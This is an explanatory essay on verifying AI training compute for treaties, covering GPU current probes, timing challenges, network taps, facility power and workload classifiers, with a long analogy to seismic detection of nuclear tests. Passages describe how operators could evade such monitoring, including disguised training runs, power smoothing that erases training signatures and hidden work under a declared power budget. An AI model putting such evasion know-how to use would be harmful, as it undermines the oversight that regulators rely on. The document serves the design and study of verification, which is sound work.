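The signal that distinguishes training from inference comes mainly from the optimizer update. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units are less active and the current dips briefly, which does not happen during inference.

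The probe sampled much faster than necessary. Most of the useful content in AI workloads lay below about 20 kilohertz, and the classifier worked almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that 99.3% of the variation in a training recording lay below 20 kilohertz. Keeping one sample in 256 leaves about 39,000 samples a second, or about 80 kilobytes a second per chip at 16 bits per sample. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 8 gigabytes a second, which is manageable. But both papers used an H200 hosted by the same firm, Amodo Design, so their agreement is weak evidence about other chips.

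The probe also responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure the chip's average power draw. It does not detect current that reaches the chip through its slot on the circuit board, which can supply up to 75 watts under the usual standard. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several chips, so a large cluster might need tens of thousands of them.

Even a perfect power meter would not reveal how many operations a chip has performed. Kimpson and colleagues write the power at any moment as

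P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy each one takes, and P₀ the power the machine draws regardless of the computation. The operator influences r through the number format, the data, where in memory the data sits and the chip's voltage. A little expensive work can therefore draw as much power as a lot of cheap work. On Nvidia's A100, their worst-case estimate is that a meter could fail to exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a number format that runs faster than the declared one. The worst case assumes that every unknown favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible, but in an actual test they hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Power readings alone are therefore poor evidence that a run stayed under a limit on operations. This does not count against using the shape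 of the signal to identify training, which Kimpson and colleagues treat as a separate question.

The operator cannot forge what the probe records but can change the work that produces the signal, usually making that work slower. Access and secrecy are bigger obstacles. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. The operator has good reason to fear the probe, because researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and weights of neural networks and even parts of users' text. A recorder that discards everything above 20 kilohertz might leak less, but this would need testing before an operator relied on it.

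Baker and colleagues propose safeguards for both sides. All parties would use the same simple, open design, and the operator could scan the devices and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. The devices would have no internet connection. The verifier would put them in enclosures that show signs of tampering and inspect some of them regularly. Much of this has precedents in nuclear inspections, but Baker and colleagues concede that it would be difficult, and nobody has yet done it for a hundred thousand devices.

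### Timing the chip's answers

A verifier who trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it can still give the chip a problem and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents four tests of this kind. The verifier sends a new random problem, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance, and checks both the answer and the time it took. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer to return the answer.

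In one test, the chip tries inputs until one produces a hash (a short, unpredictable fingerprint of the input) below a target value. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p attempts on average. The time this takes varies widely by chance, so the verifier has to average many rounds. The hash function also needs a lot of memory, which keeps the chip's memory busy.

Another search has the chip multiply large random matrices. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so this test competes with them for the same circuits. The verifier can check the product without repeating the whole calculation. A third test is a long chain of squarings, each using the result of the one before. Extra hardware cannot shorten the chain, and the timing of the squarings is far more regular than that of the searches.

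In these three tests the verifier sets a minimum rate λ at which the chip must solve problems. The chip passes if its average time per problem is no more than 1/λ.

In the remaining test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with incompressible random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it asks for a hash that the chip can calculate quickly only if the data is still there. If the operator has moved the data to make room for something else, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiments, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to notice.

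Monfared and colleagues ran the tests while the chips were also serving language models. Larger models generally delayed the test answers more. A model with 72 billion weights did not fit in the H100's memory beside the test data, and the memory test detected the overflow. The first three tests raised power use, and those based on searching or squaring noticeably slowed the language model. The memory test used almost no power or time, but it leaves only about 20 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free, enough for a model of roughly 10 billion weights at 16 bits each.

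The tests measure how much of the chip another job is using, but they don't identify the job. Monfared and colleagues tried them alongside inference, not training, and did not report miss or false-alarm rates. They also describe a way to identify the type of chip from its tiny rounding errors, but this cannot tell two H100s apart, so the response could come from a different chip of the same type. The tests may be most useful on chips that the operator reports as idle. An idle chip should respond at full speed, and testing it takes no capacity from the operator's work.

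### Traffic between chips

Network traffic is more directly linked to training than power is, because the chips exchange gradients at every step. This takes a lot of network capacity. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the internal network in Meta's cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips gives each chip 800 gigabits a second, compared with 200 for its general connections. At full speed, the internal network would carry about 8 petabytes a second.

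No verifier could store that much, so Baker and colleagues suggest taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or single chips. Engineers could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest would need new hardware close to the chips. The operator would have the most to lose from a tap, since the copied data may include weights and training examples. To limit that risk, Baker and colleagues would analyse the samples in a small computing facility where the verifier runs the machines and the operator controls what information leaves.

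A device at the edge of the data centre could reveal much less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out. If asked later, the operator has to show that the work it declared matches the hashes. The hashes alone do not disclose the data, so the verifier can keep all of them without reading the traffic. But the gateway does not record the gradient exchange inside the building, and the check works only if the operator has kept enough to reconstruct what happened.

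It is uncertain how much these devices would slow a chip down. A tap that only copies a signal should have little effect, but some proposals put a processor between the chip and everything else, so that all data must pass through it. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown from this design.

### Account records and people

Cloud providers already collect another kind of evidence for billing. Their records show which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were networked, and often include power draw and network use. These records can suggest training because few customers other than AI developers need thousands of closely connected chips for months. Ansari rates them as usable today and the most immediately available of the monitoring methods surveyed. A provider could also set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold without looking at the customer's code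 or data.

Each provider has only its own records, so a customer who rents from several providers may look small to all of them. Checks on customers' identity and ownership help with this only if providers share what they find. The largest developers often run their own data centres, and their records of their own activity are not independent evidence.

People can supply evidence that does not pass through the operator's accounts. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features on the chip, network taps, and analog sensors such as current probes. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could use the human layers with relatively little preparation, whereas the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention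 until research advances. How well the human layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run needs many engineers, so a state would find it harder to keep the run secret than to falsify a reading. But a state that controls its press and courts has ways to keep engineers quiet.

### Power and heat at the building

From outside the data hall, a verifier can measure the electricity entering the building. During a large training run, power rises and falls with each step, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds, using simulated data, that a meter should take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect this pattern.

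The logs that operators keep for their own purposes may not be good enough. In Meta's cluster, each rack's power supply calculates a running average over one second, which removes most of a one-second cycle, and the monitoring system records the result only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues also found that the power supplies consistently overstated the power the racks used, and had to correct the readings by comparing them with sensors further up the line. The equipment was designed to overstate power as a precaution, but a verifier who received only the raw logs could not know that. Anyone looking for training at this level should install a separate meter.

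Heat carries less information than electricity. Ansari notes that infrared images can help to find an undeclared data centre. But a building warms and cools far too slowly to show a one-second cycle, and the power used for cooling also changes with the weather. Heat can therefore suggest the size of a site but not what its chips are doing. Because it changes so slowly, it also reveals almost nothing about the operator's models, which makes it one of the least intrusive signals.

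### When the grid needs a smoother load

The swings in power demand that make training detectable also worry electricity companies. A sudden change in demand can cause twisting vibrations that may damage generator shafts, as *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) explains. According to *EasyRider* (2026), authorities have refused some new data centres because of the instability that training can cause. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommendations for smoothing demand and for connection rules that would limit how much a site's demand may oscillate. Honest operators therefore have strong reasons to remove the signal that a building-level monitor needs.

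Operators can smooth the power draw of training with equipment or software. *EasyRider* is a power supply for racks that combines filters, for the fastest changes, with batteries for the slower ones. If the rack's power drops by 80%, the load on the grid falls gradually over tens of seconds. Meta uses software that fills the pauses in training with calculations whose only purpose is to keep the chips drawing power. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses on a very large cluster and slowed training by less than 3%.

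Whether smoothing hides training from a sensor depends on where the smoothing happens. Batteries in the rack smooth the power drawn from the grid but not the current drawn by the chips, so a probe on a chip's cable should still record every training step. Meta's software changes what the chips themselves draw, so it would affect a probe as well as a building meter. It may leave the faster details of the current intact, but neither Kimpson and colleagues nor Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a chip running this software. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough energy store would erase any trace of training from the building's power, a case they did not simulate.

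A smooth power profile is therefore not evidence of cheating. An agreement could instead require operators to declare their smoothing equipment and settings, and place the verifier's meter between the chips and any batteries. That would recover much of the signal where equipment does the smoothing, but it would move the meter from the edge of the site into the data hall, where operators are least willing to admit inspectors.

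## How seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes

Researchers have studied the power draw and network traffic of AI chips for only a few years, but seismologists have worked on a similar problem since September 1957. That month the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to trap all its radioactive debris. Rainier released the energy of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons) of TNT, and roughly ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of comparable size. When Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, Rainier was the only underground test anyone had recorded (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*), so the scientists had to design a monitoring system from a single known case.

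### What happens at the source

An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock about equally in every direction. The squeeze travels outward as a P wave, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel, as air does in a sound wave. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This mainly produces S waves, in which the ground moves at right angles to the direction of travel. An earthquake also produces P waves, but they are only about a fifth as strong as its S waves. These P waves first push the ground away from the source in some directions and pull it toward the source in others.

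The two sources also differ in size. A fault may slip along several kilometres for seconds, while an explosion of similar strength starts in a small space and is over almost at once. Larger sources produce longer waves, so an earthquake puts more of its energy into surface waves, which spread along the ground. P and S waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, are called body waves.

Each of the discriminants below relies on one of these differences, except for the simplest, which asks only where the event happened.

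### Location and depth

Seismologists locate an event by comparing the times at which its P waves reach different stations. About 70% of earthquakes happen under the ocean (Richards 2000, *Seismology and CTBT Verification*). An explosion in the water would be very loud, and drilling deep enough into the sea floor to contain a nuclear test is impractical in most places. So if underwater microphones record nothing, an event under the ocean is an earthquake.

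Analysts can also rule out many events as explosions because they are too deep. The deepest nuclear tests took place about 2.5 kilometres down, and hardly anyone has drilled below 10 kilometres. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, treats any event confidently placed below 15 kilometres as an earthquake. Analysts measure depth by the short delay between the direct P wave and waves that first travelled up from the source and bounced off the surface. A longer delay means a deeper source.

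Depth and location can identify earthquakes but not explosions. In a 1983 study, Sykes and colleagues found that depth or a location out at sea was enough to rule out an explosion for 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above. About 2,700 earthquakes a year reach that size, so roughly 270 would remain for subtler methods.

But estimates of location and depth depend on an accurate model of the Earth. In December 1961 the United States set off Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico, at a depth of about 350 metres. Seismologists working from distant records estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, deep enough to classify it as an earthquake. They did not yet know how much the speed of seismic waves varies between regions.

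### The direction of first motion

In 1958, the experts at Geneva accepted only one way to tell explosions from earthquakes, which was the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some of them. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore proves that the event was an earthquake. Upward movements at any number of stations don't prove an explosion, because the ground may have moved down where there were no stations.

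American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to see the first movement of 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 stations, designed for a threshold of 5 kilotons. Western delegates also objected to stations run by the country under suspicion, because switching a few wires would make an upward movement register as a downward one, so an explosion would look like an earthquake. An operator who can rewrite a chip's telemetry could similarly disguise a training run as another workload.

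First motion also failed because P waves often rise gradually out of the background noise, without a clear first movement in either direction. After a series of Nevada tests in October 1958, American seismologists concluded that the first movement had to be three times as large as the noise, not twice as large, as they had assumed. The United States told the Soviet delegation that the Geneva network would reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more.

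In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s the accepted number was about zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the later count is about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's sensitivity to small events and the strength of the signal from an explosion of a given yield. Richards and Zavales think the general belief that seismology was inadequate did much to keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. We could easily make the same kind of mistake about chips, in either direction, by multiplying several uncertain estimates.

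First motion became useful again once seismologists had stations closer to the source. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives an example from Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. Distant stations usually record an upward first movement even from earthquakes in the area. A station at Urumqi, about 250 kilometres away, receives waves that left the source at a different angle, and it recorded clear downward first movements from 7 of 20 events.

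### Comparing body waves with surface waves

The test that changed the field compares two measures of the same event. The body-wave magnitude, mb, measures P waves at about one cycle per second, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, measures surface waves at about 20 seconds per cycle. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in ground movement. Since an explosion is a small source, its surface waves should be weak for the size of its P waves.

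In 1963, Brune and colleagues reported a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. When the shorter waves were of equal size, most of the earthquakes made surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from any explosion.

Longshot, an American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965, shows how the comparison works. Liebermann and Pomeroy measured its surface-wave magnitude as 3.9. For an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude, they would have expected about 6.1. The ratio of the surface waves is then

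10^(6.1 − 3.9) = 10^2.2 ≈ 160

so an earthquake that sent out P waves as strong as Longshot's would typically have made surface waves about 160 times as large. The 6.1 is an expected value for earthquakes in general, and individual earthquakes scatter around it. Longshot is also an unusually clear case. In Nevada, explosions and earthquakes lay about 0.8 units apart on average, a ratio of just over 6, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) gives 6 to 8 as typical. Liebermann and Pomeroy went on to use the method on two events in southern Algeria, and identified both as nuclear explosions.

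Weak surface waves are the sign of an explosion, but if they are too weak to detect above the noise, seismologists cannot measure Ms. This is the method's main limitation, and it means the method identifies small earthquakes better than small explosions. The method also works best when seismologists have records of earlier events from the same region, because the gap between earthquakes and explosions varies with the geology.

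### Vela Uniform and the supply of known explosions

After the disappointments at Geneva, the United States funded a large research effort called Project Vela, which began in 1959 under the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its branch for underground explosions was called Vela Uniform. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national funding. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and the government spent roughly that much. Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, with identical instruments. Until then, each institution had mostly kept its own paper records, which were hard to compare.

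Vela's planners also wanted nuclear explosions set off purely for research, but they did not get them in the early years because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on safeguards against using the explosions to develop weapons. After the 1963 treaty pushed testing underground, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in three decades, about one a week. These weapons tests incidentally gave seismologists a large set of explosions at known places to compare with a much larger set of earthquakes.

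Records of known explosions soon disproved some attractive theories. A pure outward push should produce hardly any of the surface waves that shake the ground sideways, so some seismologists proposed treating their absence as a sign of an explosion. But in the early 1960s, seismologists found that some explosions produced strong sideways waves. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a healthy lesson, because afterwards a discriminant based only on theory carried little weight until it had passed tests on real explosions and earthquakes.

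Even the catalogue of known explosions had gaps. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists documented most of them from distant stations. When regional records became available after the Soviet Union broke up, they found 26 tests they had missed, about one in thirteen. Most of these were below one kiloton. They could not have calculated this miss rate from their own network's records.

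### Closer stations and the P/S ratio

High-frequency P and S waves fade quickly with distance, so comparing them in the most detail requires stations within about 1,600 kilometres of the event. Seismologists knew about the waves recorded at these distances in the 1950s but lost interest after 1963, because they could monitor large underground tests from much farther away. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe how interest returned. NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, opened a small array of seismometers in 1985 to record high-frequency waves from events up to 3,000 kilometres away. The array became the model for arrays in other countries.

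At several cycles a second, an explosion produces stronger P waves and weaker S waves than a nearby earthquake of the same size. Analysts measure both, correct for the event's size and distance, and compare the ratio of the two with the ratios from earlier events in the region. In the late 1990s Hartse and colleagues used Chinese and Soviet nuclear tests and earthquakes in north-western China to show that this method worked at three cycles a second and above. Seismologists later used it to identify as earthquakes all the events of magnitude 3.4 or more that the international network reported near Lop Nor from 2000 to 2008.

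The best trial came in October 2006, when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. The explosion was smaller than a kiloton, with a magnitude of 4.1, and no one had recorded a nuclear explosion in that region before. The P/S ratio clearly distinguished it from nearby earthquakes. Comparing mb with Ms also worked, but less well than at older test sites, perhaps because of how deeply North Korea had buried the device.

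*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) applied the ratio to smaller events at the same site. It combined each event's P/S ratios from three stations into a single score, which measured the event's distance from the average explosion relative to how much the explosions differed from one another. Any event scoring above 16.2 would count as an outlier. The five explosions scored between 0.46 and 3.2, and the six aftershocks lay far outside the explosion group. The explosions' low scores are not evidence that the method works, because no member of a group of five can score above 3.2 under this calculation. The aftershocks' scores are evidence, although five explosions are too few to set the scale precisely. A chip monitor calibrated on a handful of training runs would have the same problem.

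### Fitting the whole record

Newer methods use much more of the seismogram than the sizes of two waves. Analysts assume a pattern of forces at the source, calculate the ground movement it would cause at each station, and adjust the pattern until the calculated and recorded movements match. The result is a moment tensor, six numbers that describe the forces. An ideal explosion pushes outward equally along all three axes. Slip on a fault pushes along one axis and pulls along another, without changing the rock's volume.

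Hoggard and colleagues, in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (2024), removed the effect of size from the six numbers of each event's moment tensor, so that each event became a point on a sphere in six dimensions. Earlier methods had assumed that each kind of event spread out evenly around its centre, but they found that the groups were elongated. A classifier that allowed for this recognised 99% of explosions (138 of 140) and 98% of earthquakes in the western United States. It missed Crowdie, a nuclear test in 1983, and a chemical explosion in a deep borehole in 2018. The Debrief reported that Hoggard put the earlier success rate at 82%. The classifier also identified every North Korean nuclear test from 2006 to 2017, which is stronger evidence because those explosions happened in a different part of the world.

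Even this classifier would raise about 150 false alarms a year if it mistook 2% of all earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above for explosions. Hoggard and colleagues present it as one measure to use alongside others. Five separate methods eventually identified a puzzling 2003 event at Lop Nor as an earthquake.

### How small an event they can identify

The table gives the smallest events that seismologists thought they could reliably identify at different dates. The last column uses the National Research Council's formulas for hard rock in regions where seismic waves travel well. In rock like Nevada's, the same magnitude would mean an explosion about two and a half to three and a half times as large. All the figures assume nobody tried to muffle the explosion.

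| Date | Stations | Smallest magnitude (mb) | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | worldwide network built under Vela | 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons |
| 1988 | only outside the Soviet Union | 4.0 | 0.3 kilotons |
| 1988 | inside the Soviet Union as well (proposed) | 3.5, or 3.0 in the view of many experts | 0.1 or 0.03 kilotons |
| 2002 | regional stations, in many well-studied areas | 3.0 | 0.03 kilotons |
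| 2012 | regional stations, in areas of special concern to the United States | about 2.8, if identification keeps up with detection | 0.02 kilotons |

With distant stations, seismologists can identify an event only if it is about half a magnitude unit larger than the smallest event they can detect. With regional stations this gap often disappears, because one or two nearby records can be good enough to measure the P/S ratio. In parts of the Middle East, though, S waves fade faster than P waves, which can make an earthquake look more like an explosion. The National Research Council wanted more work on the limits there.

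No later public assessment appears to have replaced the 2012 figures, and the American government keeps its own capabilities secret. The international network has grown since 2012. Ringdal and colleagues counted 303 certified monitoring facilities out of a planned 337 by late 2021, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. Seismologists can now probably identify an unmuffled one-kiloton nuclear explosion almost anywhere on land, and much smaller ones near sites they watch closely.

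### Why small events are harder

Each one-unit drop in magnitude makes the signal ten times weaker and earthquakes nearly ten times more numerous. On average, about 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, 59,000 reach magnitude 3 and 170,000 reach magnitude 2.5. Most never come into question as possible Soviet tests. About 183, 1,400 and 4,000 of them a year, respectively, occurred on Soviet land. If 90% of events at magnitude 4 were identified, about 18 Soviet earthquakes a year would still have needed further study.

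At small magnitudes, mine blasts can also be mistaken for nuclear tests. Mining companies use several million tons of explosives a year, and a large mine blast can pass magnitude 3. In the 1980s, some 20 American mines commonly set off blasts of about 0.2 kilotons, each perhaps tens of times a year. Mine blasts can resemble small nuclear tests in their shallow depth, weak surface waves and high P/S ratio, so the methods that separate explosions from earthquakes don't help much to tell the two apart.

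Seismologists can usually identify a mine blast by the way it was fired. To break up rock efficiently, miners divide the explosive into a hundred or more charges and fire them with short delays between them. This spreads the source over space and time, and the overlapping waves leave a characteristic pattern at high frequencies. Blasts at the surface also make low-frequency sound in the air, which a contained nuclear test mostly does not. But a single large charge fired deep underground produces the same seismic signal as a small nuclear explosion, so the evidence to tell them apart must come from leaked radioactive gas, a prior declaration or a visit to the site.

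The other look-alike from mining is the rockburst, in which the pressure in deep rock makes a tunnel wall collapse suddenly, producing a seismic signal much like a small earthquake's. First motion distinguishes rockbursts from explosions, as it does earthquakes, if the signal is strong enough. Depth does not help, because rockbursts happen at depths where someone could also have placed a bomb.

Richards describes a recurring choice between simple and more sophisticated methods. Simple methods are robust, stay the same from year to year and are easy to explain to people without technical training. More sophisticated methods work better, especially on small events, but they depend on expert judgement and keep changing. This makes them hard to write into treaty rules that diplomats can agree on in advance, even though they are the methods needed for the smallest events.

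### What carries over to chips

A good discriminant for training should come from something that training has to do. The best candidate so far is the brief dip in supply current during the optimizer update, which Gargiulo and Kulp traced to the speed of memory. A physical explanation makes a signal worth testing but doesn't replace the test. For example, Heim and colleagues expected, for plausible reasons, that training would keep chips at a fairly constant level of activity, but Patel and colleagues measured large, rapid swings in power.

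Seismologists also gained a great deal by combining methods, but only when the methods could fail separately. In AI training, swings in power and bursts of network traffic both come from exchanging gradients, so a new training method that exchanged gradients less often would weaken both signs together. A verifier who counted them as independent evidence would be overconfident. The optimizer dip has a different cause, so it is a better complement to either sign.

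A verifier of AI chips has an easier task than Vela's scientists in one respect, because anyone with access to a cluster can run a small training job as a positive control, on a chosen day and with known settings, without the diplomatic approval that a nuclear explosion needed. It is less clear how well a small job represents a frontier training run. Seismologists had the reverse problem, with many large explosions to learn from and few below one kiloton.

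The greatest difference is that rock does not change, whereas AI hardware and training methods do. Hoggard and colleagues could use decades-old explosions because granite carries waves as it did in 1983. The published power measurements already span several generations of Nvidia chips, Meta now uses software to smooth the power draw of its training, and reinforcement learning has changed what a training run consists of. A library of power readings could be out of date before a treaty relying on it took effect.

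North Korea's first test is somewhat encouraging, because the P/S ratio worked in a region without any earlier nuclear tests. But seismologists could compare the explosion with local earthquakes, which occur naturally. The equivalent for a new chip would be recordings of ordinary permitted work and of known training jobs, made before operators install the chip in large numbers. Operators and chip makers would have to supply these recordings for every new generation, and the verifier would need the right to make some of them itself.

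## Classifiers trained on labelled workloads

A verifier who has recordings of known training jobs and of ordinary permitted work can use a machine-learning algorithm to tell them apart. A program first cuts each recording into windows of a few seconds and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each window. Typical features are the average power, how much it varies, and how strongly the signal repeats from one second to the next. The algorithm then looks for combinations of features that go with each label, such as "training" or "inference". The resulting classifier takes the features of a new window and returns a label, usually with a probability. The verifier tests the classifier on recordings that were not used to fit it.

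The usefulness of a reported accuracy depends on how the test recordings differ from the training data. A test recording may come from a repeat run of a job in the training data, a new job, or a known job on a chip that is not in the training data. A classifier can be nearly perfect on repeat runs and poor on new jobs, and an inspector at someone else's data centre would mostly see new jobs.

### Recognizing supercomputer jobs

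Supercomputing centres had a use for such classifiers before anyone proposed limits on AI training. In 2014 researchers used a US National Science Foundation machine to mine cryptocurrency. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) looked for a way to detect that kind of misuse without slowing the machine down. They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. The rack ran 12 benchmark programs, 50 times each. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

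The classifier identified three of the programs without error, but found only 3% of the windows of another, mostly because it confused that program with two similar ones. It did well on programs that used a lot of power or had a distinctive rhythm, and much worse on programs with a flat current. A large training run uses a lot of power and has a strong rhythm, so these results are mildly encouraging for detecting one.

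Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the idea in 2021 on a single IBM server, with power meters at the wall. They wanted to help a scheduler decide when to run each job, and on which of a system's processors, so that power demand could follow a changing electricity supply. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision P (the share of its labels that are right) with recall R (the share of real cases it finds):

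F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Köhler and colleagues reached 98% when each benchmark always ran the same way. With a different implementation and varying numbers of parallel processes, the score fell to about 85%. Changing a job's settings can therefore make it harder for a classifier to recognise.

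Both studies assumed that nobody was trying to hide what they were running, and both classifiers could identify only programs they had been trained on. Copos and Peisert considered the second limitation acceptable because 10 to 50 applications often make up 60 to 80% of the work at a supercomputing centre. That argument is much weaker for an AI company that keeps rewriting its own code.

### Telemetry from nine kinds of chip

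Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest test on AI chips, using the nine readings that Nvidia's software reports once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 chip-hours in total.

| Kind of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | image recognition, small language models, models of 7 to 70 billion weights |
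| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, the rest images and speech |
| Other | 185 | 65 scientific, 36 mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous |

They count 162 distinct workloads, although their own breakdowns by category add up to only 149 or 152.

A random forest of 400 trees used 166 features to label each 30-second window as training or not. Of these features, 117 are simple statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings. The others measure things like repetition over time and how quickly memory fills at the start of a job. The classifier was right for 98.2% of windows, caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely reduced performance. A simpler method that only adds up weighted features reached 89.8% accuracy, so a lot of the information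 is in how the features combine.

Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as the result for ordinary work, but the test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones. For undisguised work alone, they report that the classifier was 100% accurate on new runs of jobs it had examples of, and 97.6% accurate when tested on a workload they had left out of the examples entirely. The 97.6% is the better guide for a verifier, who will seldom have recorded an operator's jobs in advance.

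The classifier also worked on chip models it had no examples from. When it was fitted to eight of the nine chip models and tested on the ninth, it was perfect for eight of the nine choices and at least 99.4% accurate for the other, the B200. Fitting to a single chip model worked less well. A classifier fitted to one data-centre chip was still more than 90% accurate on the others, but one fitted to a gaming or laptop chip often fell below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. A verifier should therefore collect examples from many chip models.

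The near-perfect transfer to new chips is a weaker result than it looks, because the jobs in each test came from the same catalogue as the training examples. Most of them probably had counterparts among those examples, which would explain why the classifier did better on an unknown chip than on an unknown job.

All nine chip models also came from Nvidia, and other makers' chips behave differently. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips from several makers, found that Nvidia chips draw 50 to 60% as much power in decode as in prefill. The figure was 75% for SambaNova's chips and 100% for Cerebras's. A classifier that recognises inference partly by the drop in power when the model starts to write its answer cannot use that clue on a Cerebras chip.

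### Supply current and the optimizer update

Gargiulo and Kulp used far less hardware, a single H200, but measured a much faster signal, the chip's supply current. They ran 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights in inference and in three training modes: full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged) and gradient accumulation (which runs several batches before each optimizer update). They recorded each model in each mode, along with 25 non-AI workloads, ten times for five seconds, which gave 930 recordings.

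Their classifier first decides whether a recording is of AI work and, if it is, whether that work is training. Its 30 features describe only the shape and frequencies of the current, not its absolute size. To test the classifier, they held out every recording of some models and fitted it to the rest. It was 97% accurate, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.955. Training made up 510 of the 930 recordings, so labelling every recording as training would have been 54.8% accurate.

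The optimizer update appears as a brief dip in the current because the chip does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp mostly ran batches of eight 512-token texts. In a forward pass over such a batch, the chip typically uses a weight in thousands of multiplications after fetching it from memory, so the arithmetic units stay busy. In the update, the chip fetches the weight, its gradient and usually two running averages, does a handful of operations and writes most of the numbers back. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the forward pass, the backward pass and the update differ most at frequencies below 200 Hz.

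A dip in current alone does not prove an update, because current also drops when the chip is idle. During an update, however, most of the signal lies at low frequencies, while an idle chip mainly shows high-frequency noise and a steady tone at 500 kilohertz.

Gargiulo and Kulp arranged their jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A run that updates its weights less than once in five seconds would produce some recordings without one, and they did not test the classifier on such recordings. A verifier could handle honest runs of this kind by recording for longer. Deliberately hiding the update is a separate problem, and both 2026 studies found some disguises that sharply reduced detection.

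### What the energy argument shows

Training uses about three times as much energy per token as reading the same text in inference. This difference is also why Rahman and Tajdari expect detection to work in the long run. They speculate that energy-based features may become more important as evaders learn to defeat the others.

A power meter measures only the product of energy per token and tokens per second, so high power may mean that a chip is training a model or that it is processing prompts quickly.

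The factor of three is also small compared with the differences within inference. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured the energy that an A100 uses to read a prompt of about 112,000 tokens with a language model of 8 billion weights. Reading took 0.009 joules per token with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 0.068 with a standard, less optimized program. With vLLM, writing a token took about 750 times as much energy as reading one. The table converts these figures into the number of tokens a chip could process with one million joules. Its training row is an estimate based on three times the lowest reading energy per token.

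| Use of the chip | Energy per token | Tokens per million joules |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt with vLLM | 0.009 J | about 110 million |
| Training (estimate) | 0.027 J | about 37 million |
| Reading a prompt with the standard program | 0.068 J | about 15 million |
| Writing an answer with vLLM | about 6.7 J | about 150,000 |

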